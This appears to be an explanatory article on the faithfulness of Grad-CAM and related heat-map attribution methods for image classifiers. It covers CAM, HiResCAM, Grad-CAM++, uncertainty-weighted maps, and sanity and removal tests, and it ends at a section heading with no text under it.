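# Are Grad-CAM and similar heat maps faithful to what a model uses, and does weighting them by uncertainty help?

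## What does a heat map claim to show, and what would make it faithful?

Gradient-weighted class activation mapping (Grad-CAM) draws a heat map over an image to indicate which parts mattered to a neural network's output. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) proposed it in *Grad-CAM* for convolutional neural networks, then the standard networks for images. It works on a trained network without retraining. Grad-CAM is one of a family of attribution methods, which score each region of an image by its importance to one output of a model. The resulting picture is called an attribution map, or heat map.

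Researchers use these maps to check whether a network reached its answer from sensible evidence, which matters in fields such as medicine. Grad-CAM and its close relatives remain the usual choice there. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging* (Bhati, Nahata and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 32 studies involving three-dimensional scans, 21 of which used these methods. Researchers also apply Grad-CAM to networks it wasn't designed for. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identified 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a close variant to vision transformers, a newer kind of image network. Most of those papers do not fully describe how they adapted the method.

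People often read such a map as showing where the network "looked". That reading combines several claims, some of which can be true while others are false. These claims are easiest to tell apart when the map looks wrong.

### The boat and the water

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, by Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), a classifier correctly labelled a photograph "boat", but the heat map highlighted the water. The experiment compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes of object. One was a deep convolutional network. The other was a Fisher vector model, an older design that summarises the edges and textures of small patches and classifies the summary with a simple linear classifier. The two models' average precision on boats was fairly close, at 77.2 for the network and 70.9 for the older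 model, where 100 means that every boat photograph ranks above all the others.

Their heat maps had little in common. For the network, the warm colours followed the outline of the boat. For the Fisher vector model they lay along the bottom of the picture, on the water. (These maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, a different method from Grad-CAM, which passes the score for a class backwards through the model and divides it up until each pixel holds a share. The problem of how to read the map is the same.)

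The evidence suggests that the second map was not broken. In a picture of a shipwreck on land, the outline of the wreck still counted as evidence for "boat" in the network. The Fisher vector model, however, registered strong evidence against "boat" and classified the picture as "aeroplane". In other photographs, sails that rose in front of the horizon and a person who blocked the view of the water also received negative values.

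A wreck on land differs from a boat at sea in many ways besides the missing water, so that test is only suggestive. Lapuschkin and colleagues ran a cleaner test with horses, in which only one thing changed. About a fifth of the horse photographs in the benchmark carried a copyright tag, and the Fisher vector model's heat maps highlighted it. Cutting the tag out of a picture made the model miss the horse, and pasting it into a picture of a sports car made the model label that picture "horse".

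So the odd-looking maps were good evidence of how a flawed classifier worked. As *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out, a model that recognises boats by water will fail on a boat on a trailer.

### From pixels to a score

An image classifier takes in a grid of pixel values and returns one number, called the class score or logit, for each class. A final step, called softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

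A convolutional network processes an image in layers. Each convolutional layer has many filters, which are small grids of learned numbers. The layer slides each filter across its input and records how strongly the pattern at each position matches. The result is a feature map, a grid that shows where one learned feature is present. Filters near the input tend to respond to edges and colours, and later ones to larger things such as parts of objects. Later feature maps are also coarse. In the last convolutional layers of VGG, a network that Selvaraju and colleagues used, a feature map has only 14 by 14 cells, so each cell in a Grad-CAM heat map covers a sizeable block of the photograph.

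Grad-CAM adds a network's feature maps together into one picture, using gradients to set the weight of each map. A gradient here is the rate at which a class score, such as the score for "boat", changes when a number inside the network changes by a tiny amount. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all the feature maps at once, so gradient methods need little computation.

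A gradient describes the effect of small changes, which is not all one might want to know. Lapuschkin and colleagues saw this with a network that plays Breakout, the video game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Relevance maps highlighted the ball, while gradient maps highlighted the area around it. The researchers interpreted that area as the places where the ball would have to be to change the network's predictions most steeply. The two maps can both be correct because they measure different things, but a viewer can't tell from the colours alone which of these a map shows.

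Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that "importance" has no rigorous definition in this field. A photograph has many thousands of pixels and the classifier gives one score, so there are infinitely many ways to divide credit for the score among the pixels. Most people rely on the causal intuition that removing an important region should lower the score. But a photograph with a hole in it is a strange input, and the score may fall because of the hole rather than the missing content.

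*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion paper about language models whose definitions apply equally well to images, treats a heat map as a set of claims about which parts of the input were more relevant than others. Methods that rely on such maps also assume that each part contributes independently. If a classifier responds to a mast only when there is water around it, separate numbers for the mast and the water cannot express that dependence.

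### Faithfulness, plausibility and localisation

Someone who calls a heat map good may be judging it by any of three standards. Faithfulness is how well the map matches what the model used to reach its output. Plausibility is how convincing or human-like the map looks, regardless of what the model used. Localisation is how well the map overlaps an object or lesion that people have marked.

The water map is faithful, or close to it. It fails on localisation because most of its warm area falls outside any box drawn around the boat, and a viewer who expects the hull to matter will find it implausible. A second method that always highlights the most prominent object in the scene would, for the same classifier, produce a map that covers the hull. That map would overlap the box and seem plausible to the viewer, but it would misrepresent what the classifier uses. It is the more worrying of the two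 maps because it gives people a reason to trust the classifier on a boat in a dry dock, where there is no water. Jacovi and Goldberg make the same point with a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may act on reasoning the model never used.

Plausibility depends on the viewer. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) defines it as agreement with the user's understanding of how the model works. By that definition, the water map becomes plausible to anyone who has already heard about the shipwreck, even though neither the map nor the classifier has changed.

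Another weakness of localisation as a test is that the wrong cue can lie inside the right object. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using pictures from an image search engine. Grad-CAM maps suggested that the network relied on faces and hairstyles, and in the search results 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added male nurses and female doctors to the training set, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%, which gives the maps some support. But a face falls inside any box drawn around a nurse, so those maps would have scored well on localisation, and the score would not have revealed the stereotype. Their paper still lists localising the target category among the marks of a "good" visual explanation, but it tests faithfulness separately.

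Jacovi and Goldberg argue that experts cannot judge whether a map is faithful. People who could tell how the model reached its answer would not need an explanation, so their judgement measures plausibility instead. Showing that people work better with the maps does not establish that the maps are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

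Medical studies often produce this kind of evidence. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, Grad-CAM maps matched the regions that experts identified in 74.7% of cases, and in 86.7% of evaluations the experts reported more trust after seeing the explanations. The study correctly concludes that these figures support the plausibility of the maps but don't establish how the network arrived at its predictions. Of the 32 studies that Bhati and colleagues reviewed, only four measured the quality of the explanations quantitatively.

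Faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. A heat map reduces a long computation to a small picture, so it must lose some information, and with enough searching one can nearly always find an input on which it misleads. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose judging how faithful a method is for a particular model, task and kind of input. This is hard to measure because nobody has a correct answer to compare the map with, so researchers use proxies, each with its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, with conclusions that can vary across tasks and models.

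### Three things called "attention"

The word "attention" causes a good deal of the trouble, because it has at least three uses in this literature.

Where a model "looks" often means a heat map of the kind described so far. The map is computed after the model has given its answer, and deleting it would not change that answer. A convolutional network processes every pixel it receives, so strictly speaking it does not look anywhere in particular.

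Some models compute attention weights and use them to produce an answer, so changing the weights can change the answer. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and represents each one as a token, which is a list of numbers. An attention layer then computes a weight for every pair of tokens, which determines how much information passes from one to the other. Wall and colleagues explain that the resulting table records how strongly tokens interact, whereas a feature map records where a feature is present. A picture of the weights is still not necessarily a faithful explanation, because after the first layer each token already mixes information from several patches. A large weight on the "water" token may therefore bring in information that came from the hull.

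The third kind of attention is human attention. In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) showed people a blurred image with a written question about it, and had them sharpen the regions they needed in order to answer. Those regions make up a human attention map. The models of the time did not appear to use the same regions as people did. This finding is about how closely the models resemble humans. A model may well reach its answer in a way that no person would, and a faithful map of that model ought to differ from the human one.

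*U-CAM* (Patro, Lunayach and colleagues, 2019) uses "attention" for the weights inside the model, for pictures made from gradients, and for the regions that people uncovered. "Improved attention" can therefore mean that the model computes something different, that the picture has changed, or that the picture is closer to the regions people uncovered.

### Where uncertainty comes in

*U-CAM* combines heat maps with separate research on estimating when to doubt a model's prediction. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, distinguish two main types of uncertainty.

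Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. In a photograph taken in thick fog, a grey shape might be a boat or a shed, and more training photographs would not settle which, because the information is missing from this one. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. A sharp, well-lit photograph of a boat on a trailer can produce it if every boat in the training set was afloat, because many settings of the parameters fit the training photographs equally well but disagree about this one. More data of the right kind would reduce it. Predictive uncertainty measures the total. For a boat on a trailer in thick fog, it would include both kinds, and one could not tell from the total alone how much came from the fog and how much from the trailer.

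Patro and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that softmax probabilities compare the classes with one another and give no information about uncertainty in the model. A network whose only classes are "boat", "car" and "aeroplane" must divide its probability among those three even when the photograph shows a teapot, and it may put nearly all of it on one.

The idea to be tested is that a map, or a model, improves if it favours the regions about which the classifier is certain. Patro and colleagues state this as their objective because they consider uncertain regions a main source of wrong answers. But uncertainty is primarily a property of a whole prediction, so to connect it with regions they take the gradient of an uncertainty measure with respect to the features and reverse its sign. They use this "certainty gradient" during training to change what the model learns.

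The effect of uncertainty weighting on faithfulness depends on whether it changes the heat map or the classifier. If the classifier stays the same and the uncertain regions of its map are toned down, the map becomes less faithful when one of those regions drove the answer. If training changes the classifier, it may become more accurate and may rely on different regions, but whether a heat map matches what the new classifier uses has to be checked separately.

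Low uncertainty also doesn't show that a region contains the right object. In the PASCAL photographs, boats and water nearly always appeared together, so a classifier trained on them may have little uncertainty about the water. Favouring the certain regions could then make the classifier rely more on this shortcut. Whether it does could be tested in the same way that exposed the copyright tag, by changing the region and checking whether the answer changes.

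## How does Grad-CAM work, and can it highlight regions the model did not use?

Grad-CAM grew out of an older method, class activation mapping (CAM), which divides a network's class score exactly among the regions of the image. CAM works on only one kind of network. Grad-CAM works on almost any convolutional network, but it loses that exactness.

### Class activation mapping

*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) describes CAM, which needs a network that ends with global average pooling followed by a single linear layer. Global average pooling averages each feature map from the last convolutional layer over all its cells, leaving one number per map. The linear layer then multiplies each number by a learned weight for the class and adds up the results to get the class score.

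Let Aₖ(p) be the value of feature map k at cell p, Z the number of cells, and wₖ the weight that links feature map k to the class "boat". The score for "boat" is

S = Σₖ wₖ × (1/Z) Σₚ Aₖ(p)

(The linear layer may also add a constant, called a bias. It is the same for every image, so it says nothing about this one.) The formula goes through the feature maps one at a time, but the order of addition makes no difference, and one can equally well go cell by cell:

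S = (1/Z) Σₚ ( Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(p) )

The term in the large brackets is the CAM value of cell p, so the score is the average of the values in the map. If one cell had a positive value and all the others were zero, the whole score would come from that cell.

Each class has its own weights, so one photograph gives a different map for each class. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the map for "dome" covers the round upper part of a building and the map for "palace" covers the flat part below it.

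Many networks of the time instead ended with several fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the layer before. Zhou and colleagues had to replace those layers with pooling and a linear layer, then train the result further on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes. The share of images for which VGG's top prediction was wrong rose from 31.2% to 33.4%. For AlexNet, an older network, it rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and fell to 44.9% only after they added two more convolutional layers. Another drawback is that the map explains the retrained network rather than the original one that somebody wanted to understand.

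### From CAM to Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues wanted to leave the network unchanged, so if it had no single weight wₖ for each feature map, they used the gradient instead.

1. Run the image through the network. Keep the feature maps of one convolutional layer, usually the last, and the raw class score.
2. Run one backward pass to get the gradient of the score for every cell of every feature map. Call it gₖ(p). A feature map with 14 by 14 cells has 196 gradients.
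3. Average the gradients of each feature map over its cells, which gives one weight per feature map: αₖ = (1/Z) Σₚ gₖ(p).
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add the results together: Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(p).
5. Set every negative value to zero. This operation is called ReLU.
6. Enlarge the small grid to the size of the photograph. Bilinear interpolation fills in the pixels between cell centres by blending the values of the nearest cells.

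The score in the first step can be any output for which one can compute a gradient, such as a word in an image caption or an answer in visual question answering.

Steps 2 and 3 each involve an approximation. The first uses the gradient to approximate the layers after the feature maps as if they only multiplied and added, though they may do something more complicated. The second averages 196 gradients into one number. This averaging isn't necessary, because the backward pass has already computed a separate gradient for every cell. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) suggests that it is a holdover from CAM, where the network itself does the averaging.

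Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU to show only evidence for the class, because they expected negative cells to belong to other objects in the picture. They tested this choice by drawing boxes around the hottest areas of the maps. The share of ImageNet images with a wrong class or a badly placed box was 59.65% with the ReLU and 74.98% without it. A version that ignored the sign of each gradient did slightly better, at 58.19%, but they thought its maps looked a bit worse. They noted that most ImageNet pictures contain only one class of object, so the test could not show whether a map confuses two classes. These comparisons measured localisation and appearance, so they don't show whether the maps are faithful to what the model uses.

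### The original test of faithfulness

Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM's faithfulness by comparing its maps with occlusion maps. To make an occlusion map, they covered each patch of a photograph in turn, ran the network again and recorded how much the class score changed. They then measured how similarly the two maps ranked the regions by importance, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when the order is identical and 0 when there is no relation.

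Grad-CAM's correlation averaged 0.254 over 2,510 PASCAL VOC photographs, compared with 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, which traces positive signals back to individual pixels. Multiplying Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation gave a sharper picture and a correlation of 0.261. Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than the existing methods.

The figures support that ranking, although CAM needs a retrained network, so its map and Grad-CAM's do not explain quite the same model. But a correlation of about 0.25 is low. The Grad-CAM and occlusion maps rank the regions in largely different orders, and the experiment can't show which map is wrong. The occlusion map also depends on patch size. The researchers tried patches from 10 to 90 pixels wide and found 35 a good compromise between sharp results and a smooth appearance, which is again a judgement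 about how the map looks.

Another of their experiments shows that a bright region is a poor guide to the size of the score. They altered a photograph of a cat and a dog imperceptibly, so that VGG gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "tiger cat" practically zero. The Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" still highlighted the cat. Selvaraju and colleagues present this as robustness, and the map may well show correctly where the remaining evidence for a cat lies. But a viewer who saw only the map could not tell that the network had almost ruled out a cat, because the usual display stretches every map to the same range of colours, whatever the score.

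### One weight for a whole feature map

Draelos and Carin traced a more basic fault to the averaging step. It can appear even in a network with a single feature map of four cells, followed by one linear layer that has a separate weight for each cell and no bias. Changing a cell's value changes the score in proportion to that cell's weight, so the gradients are the weights.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Sum |
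|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | |
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | |
| Contribution to the score | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Grad-CAM | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 |

The class score is 7, and 6 of that comes from the bottom right cell. The top left cell contributes nothing, so changing its value from 4 to 0 or 400 would leave the score at 7.

Grad-CAM averages the four gradients, which gives 1, and multiplies the whole feature map by that average. The brightest cell in the resulting heat map is the top left, which had no effect on the score. The cell that contributed most to the score is half as bright. The top row, which the network did not use, contains 5 of the map's 8 units of heat.

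The same pattern can occur with a photograph. Suppose a feature map responds to smooth blue areas, and in the later layers those responses raise the "boat" score only near the bottom of the picture, where water usually is. Because the average gradient is positive, Grad-CAM will highlight the sky along with the water, and it will highlight the sky more if the feature map responds more strongly there.

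Draelos and Carin's alternative, HiResCAM, leaves out the averaging. It multiplies each cell by its own gradient and then adds up the feature maps:

HiResCAM(p) = Σₖ gₖ(p) Aₖ(p)

In the example this gives 0, 0, 1 and 6, which are exactly the contributions to the score. The same is true of any network with one fully connected layer after its last convolutional layer. The gradient for each cell then equals the cell's weight, so each HiResCAM value is what that cell adds to the score, and the values sum to the score minus the bias.

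*Grad-CAM++*, a well-known refinement of Grad-CAM, doesn't remove the fault. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) proposed it because Grad-CAM often misses some objects when a picture contains several of one kind, or covers only part of an object. They attribute this to averaging the gradients, which favours features that occupy a large area. In their illustration, three feature maps that respond in 15, 4 and 2 of 80 cells receive weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smaller ones appear faint in the heat map. Grad-CAM++ instead uses a weighted sum of the positive gradients, which makes the weights more even. But it still gives each feature map a single weight. In the four-cell example, any method that does this with a positive weight produces the same heat map as Grad-CAM, with its peak in the wrong corner.

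In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) calculated a limit on the error that averaging the gradients introduces. For a small change in the feature maps, the change in the score is approximately the sum of each cell's change multiplied by its gradient. Replacing the separate gradients with their average adds an error to this prediction. The error's upper limit is proportional to the distance between the two sets of numbers, which is the square root of the summed squared differences. In the four-cell example, the gradients are 0, 0, 1 and 3 and Grad-CAM uses 1 for every cell, so the distance is √6, or about 2.4. For comparison, the distance between the gradients and zero is √10, or about 3.2.

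They then compared Grad-CAM with the best approximation that fits a single spatial pattern to the gradients and applies it to all the feature maps. Grad-CAM also uses a single pattern, but it is always flat. They proved that Grad-CAM's error limit is never smaller than the fitted pattern's, and that the two are equal only when the flat pattern is a best fit. On real images, the fitted pattern retained just 30–35% of the gradients' energy (the sum of their squares). Grad-CAM can't retain more than that at the same layer, so its averaging discarded at least about two-thirds of the gradients' energy in those networks.

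### Where the fault disappears

Averaging the gradients of a feature map loses no information if they are all equal. They are equal for the last feature maps in networks that CAM can handle, which end with global average pooling followed by one linear layer.

The proof takes a few lines. Increase one cell of feature map k by a tiny amount d. The average of that feature map rises by d/Z, and the linear layer multiplies it by wₖ, so the score rises by wₖd/Z. The gradient is therefore

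gₖ(p) = wₖ/Z

This expression doesn't contain the position p on the right-hand side, so every cell in the feature map has the same gradient. The average of identical numbers is that number, and so αₖ is also wₖ/Z. Putting this into the formulas, and leaving the ReLU aside for the moment, gives

- CAM(p) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(p)
- Grad-CAM(p) = (1/Z) Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(p)
- HiResCAM(p) = (1/Z) Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(p)

Rescaling the map to the display's colour range removes the constant 1/Z, so the three pictures are identical. Selvaraju and colleagues proved that Grad-CAM matches CAM here, and Draelos and Carin extended the result to HiResCAM.

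The widely used networks ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet end this way. The case of the sky and the water cannot arise at their last layer, because after pooling the network cannot treat blue at the top differently from blue at the bottom. VGG and AlexNet, on which Selvaraju and colleagues ran many of their experiments, end in several fully connected layers, so the averaging fault can still affect them.

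The proof also depends on the layer, because it requires the feature maps to go straight into the pooling step. If someone applies Grad-CAM to an earlier layer of a ResNet, more convolutions lie in between, and the gradients can again differ from cell to cell. Earlier layers are appealing because their grids are finer. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues point out that changing how the gradients are weighted makes no difference at the last block of a ResNet, so any extra spatial detail has to come from an earlier layer.

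### What the picture leaves out even then

The proof applies to cells rather than to the pixels people look at. A cell's value depends on a large patch of the photograph around it, called its receptive field, but the heat map places the heat on the small block at the centre of that patch. A hot cell on the hull of a boat may therefore get its value partly from the water beside the hull, and the map does not distinguish the two.

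The ReLU hides evidence against a class. Suppose four cells contribute 0, −5, 1 and 6 to the score, for a total of 2. After the ReLU, the map shows 0, 0, 1 and 6, the same as in the example where the score was 7. Applying a ReLU would also blank out the sails that counted against "boat" in the Fisher vector model, and a viewer could not tell them from places that had no effect. Selvaraju and colleagues partly remedy this by reversing the sign of the gradients and drawing a second map of the regions that count against the class.

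Enlarging the grid by interpolation adds smooth shading between cell centres that the network never computed. The brightest point of the enlarged map always falls on the centre of a cell. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues note that an object narrower than a cell can lie between two centres, where no choice of weights can put the peak. They estimate from the geometry that an object should cover at least about two by two cells, and in their experiments the threshold was between 3.3 and 4.5 cells. Four cells make up about 2% of the image on a 14 by 14 grid and about 8% on a 7 by 7 grid, which is larger than many tumours in brain scans.

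### How far HiResCAM's guarantee reaches

Draelos and Carin measured Grad-CAM's error on photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012. They first had to modify their networks, because the two methods would have produced the same maps on an ordinary ResNet or DenseNet. They replaced the pooling step with an extra convolutional layer followed by one fully connected layer, so that the contribution of each cell is known exactly. They calculated the distance between each heat map and the true contributions, where 0 means a perfect match.

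HiResCAM's distance was 0 for all 20 classes. Grad-CAM's average distance on the modified ResNet ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes, with boats at 0.96. On the modified DenseNet it ranged from 0.70 for potted plants to 2.80 for aeroplanes.

HiResCAM's result is perfect because its map and the reference map come from the same formula, so it is not an experimental finding. Grad-CAM's distances do show that the averaging matters in trained networks and that its effect varies several-fold between classes. It is hard to judge how serious a distance of 1 or 3 is, because the comparison includes no random or evenly coloured map. The practical stakes are clearer in two chest scans for which a network had reported lung abnormalities. HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and chest wall, which would have led a doctor to suspect that the network was relying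 on the wrong organ. These cases were hand-picked, so they don't show how often this happens.

The guarantee applies to the last convolutional layer of a network when a single fully connected layer follows that layer. Draelos and Carin state that it does not extend to networks with several fully connected layers, and that they know of no gradient method with a comparable guarantee for every architecture and layer.

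A gradient can fail in these deeper endings even when nobody averages it. Let a and b be the values of two cells, and suppose the remaining layers compute

S = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b)

Two fully connected layers are enough for a model to use cells that its heat map leaves blank. Suppose cells a and b are both 1, giving a score of 1. Removing either cell leaves the score at 1, because the other is sufficient, but removing both lowers it to 0. A tiny change to either cell has no effect on the score, so both gradients are zero, and HiResCAM and Grad-CAM both produce blank maps. This problem is called gradient saturation. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 papers on these methods, still lists it among the recurring gaps, along with low resolution and uncertain faithfulness.

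### A network that cannot use the bottom of the picture

If part of an image cannot affect a network's output, a faithful map must leave that part blank. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) applies this idea in a theorem and an experiment.

The theorem concerns a small, untrained network with one convolutional layer, a pooling step that keeps the largest value in each block, and one linear layer. The weights that connect the linear layer to the lower half of the feature maps are all zero, so apart from a narrow strip at the border the lower half of the image cannot influence the score. The other weights are random. If the network has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value of a cell is at least

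((V − 20)/√V) × √(h′w′/16π) × (τ²/hw) × ‖m‖

Here V is the number of filters, h by w and h′ by w′ are the sizes of the feature maps before and after pooling, and τ is the spread of the random weights. The last term, ‖m‖, is the square root of the summed squares of the pixel values in the patch under the cell. It is above zero unless the patch is completely black, so the expected heat is positive across the image, including the half that cannot affect the score.

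The averaging again causes this. Each feature map's weight comes entirely from the upper half, but Grad-CAM applies it to the lower half as well.

The theorem concerns the expected value, which is an average over networks with random weights. The weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so before the ReLU a cell in the unused half has an even chance of a value below zero. The ReLU sets negative values to zero and keeps positive ones, so the average is above zero even though only roughly half of these networks would highlight a given unused cell. The experiment matters more because the theorem applies only to untrained networks.

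Taimeskhanov and colleagues trained a version of VGG on ImageNet. They permanently set to zero the weights connecting the bottom nine of the 14 rows in its last feature maps to the next layer. As a result, the bottom 54 of an image's 224 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image, could not affect the output. The network still classified images reasonably well, with the correct class among its top five guesses for 87.0% of images, compared with 90.4% for the same network without this restriction.

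They then made two sets of 100 pictures. Each picture showed one animal in the upper part and another of the same kind at the bottom. They made one set by pasting together pairs of photographs and the other with an image generator. For each heat map, they took the square root of the sum of squared values in the unused strip and divided it by the same quantity for the whole map. The table shows the results multiplied by 100.

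| Method | How it weights a feature map | Pasted photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | Separate gradient for each cell | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | Score when the feature map masks the image | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | Drop in score when the feature map is removed | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | Average gradient, with more weight on active cells | 23.8 | 22.8 |
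| Grad-CAM++ | Weighted sum of positive gradients | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | Search for weights that keep the score high | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | Main pattern in the feature maps, whatever the class | 51.7 | 55.8 |

These scores are not percentages of the heat, because the calculation takes a square root. The strip covers 24% of the picture, so an evenly coloured map would score about 49. Grad-CAM scored 22.7, a little under half of that, which is still a good deal of colour in a strip that should have none. Eigen-CAM did worse than an evenly coloured map.

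Three of the methods that failed, Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM and Opti-CAM, measure or search for a feature map's effect on the score instead of averaging gradients. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM still did only slightly better than Grad-CAM. All the failing methods give each feature map a single weight, and choosing that weight more accurately can't help if the network uses one part of the map and ignores another.

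Blurring from interpolation can't explain the result either. The five rows of cells that the network uses cover only the top 80 rows of pixels, and the unused strip begins 90 rows below them, much too far for the blur to reach.

HiResCAM assigns zero to any cell with no connection to the score, because that cell's gradient is zero. But even a method that gets every cell right can leave out regions that the network used. HiResCAM's maps were blank over the bottom 61% of the picture, although only the bottom 24% was unusable. The network could use the strip in between, which is more than a third of the image, but HiResCAM could never highlight it. This happens because the receptive fields are large. The lowest usable cells respond to pixels as far as 90 rows below their own blocks, and the heat map assigns all of that influence to the blocks.

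This network is an extreme case. Ordinary training does not set nine rows of weights to zero, a network that ends in global average pooling could not have such a block at that point, and the researchers deliberately put an animal where it would activate the feature maps. The experiment proves that these methods can highlight regions that had no influence on the output of a trained network with respectable accuracy, but it does not measure how often this happens in everyday use.

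### Smoother maps and what they cost

The averaging fault is hard to notice because it tends to make maps look better. Draelos and Carin showed online workers 250 pairs of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps from the modified ResNet, without saying which was which. For most classes, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object. The Grad-CAM maps also overlapped the marked objects slightly better. For aeroplanes, the workers found Grad-CAM more focused on the object in 60% of judgements and HiResCAM in 14%, yet this was the class where Grad-CAM's maps were furthest from the locations the network had used.

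Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) studied this trade-off more generally in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. The plain gradient of the score with respect to each pixel usually looks like grainy static. They argue that much of this grain reflects how the network responds, though many people treat it as noise to clean up. Networks that use ReLU between their layers have sharp bends in their response, so a small change in one pixel can matter while the same change in a neighboring pixel does not. A method that smooths the grain away in effect explains a smoother substitute for the network.

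Expected frequency measures how grainy a map is. It is low for a map of soft blobs and high for one that changes sharply from pixel to pixel. The difference in expected frequency between the plain gradient and another map estimates the "explanation gap", or how far the substitute has moved from the original. On ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, Grad-CAM's gap was 0.130, about half the plain gradient's expected frequency of 0.263. The next largest gap among the six other methods was 0.031. Grad-CAM also had the largest gap on a vision transformer, at 0.041. On a smaller convolutional network its gap was 0.097, just behind the 0.104 of SmoothGrad, a method that averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image.

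The ResNet-50 result does not contradict the proof that Grad-CAM is exact at the last layer of a ResNet. The proof concerns how much each cell of a coarse grid contributed to the score, while the gap concerns individual pixels, and a map with 7 by 7 cells cannot show which pixels inside a receptive field made the difference. The gap is also only a rough proxy for faithfulness, because it compares how grainy two maps are, not which regions they highlight. A map that was as grainy as the plain gradient but highlighted the wrong side of the picture would have a gap of zero.

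Mehrpanah and colleagues also smoothed the network itself by retraining the small convolutional network with a rounded version of ReLU. The expected frequency of its plain gradient fell from 0.390 to 0.202. That is smoother than Grad-CAM's map of the original network, at 0.293, and the gap is zero because no substitute is involved. But the retrained network is a different model, so its gradient doesn't explain the original network's predictions.

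## Which tests can expose an unfaithful map?

Researchers test the faithfulness of heat maps in two main ways. Randomisation tests change the model and check whether the heat map changes with it. Removal tests change the image, usually starting with the regions the map ranks highest, and check how the model's output changes. Both kinds of test can expose an unfaithful map, but passing them doesn't prove that a map is faithful. Different removal tests also often favour different maps.

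### Scrambling the network

A heat map that doesn't depend on what the network has learned can't explain it. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

The first test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output to the input, and produces a new heat map after each step until no trained weights remain. A variant randomizes only one layer at a time and leaves the others intact.

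In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on the result. Such a network can only memorise the labels. It reached more than 95% accuracy on its training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. The researchers then compared its heat maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

They used Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs, and smaller networks trained on images of handwritten digits and clothing. They compared maps by rank correlation, with and without the signs of the values, and by the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two pictures patch by patch. They also measured whether edges in the two maps run in the same directions.

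Adebayo and colleagues concluded that plain gradients and Grad-CAM pass both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation, fail. Their maps hardly changed even when every layer was random, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks outlines without using a trained model. Guided Grad-CAM had the highest correlation with occlusion maps in the original Grad-CAM paper, so the two kinds of test gave opposite results for it.

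Two other methods had mixed results. One multiplies the gradient by the pixel values. The other, Integrated Gradients, adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph and then multiplies by the pixel values. With both methods, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had scrambled several blocks of layers. The rank correlation ignoring signs also stayed high, but when signs were included it fell to zero almost immediately, a change that someone looking only at the shapes would have missed.

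Grad-CAM's pass was also imperfect. On Inception v3, its SSIM scores were among the highest, close to those of the two failing methods, so by this measure its maps changed little.

### Why a pass proves little

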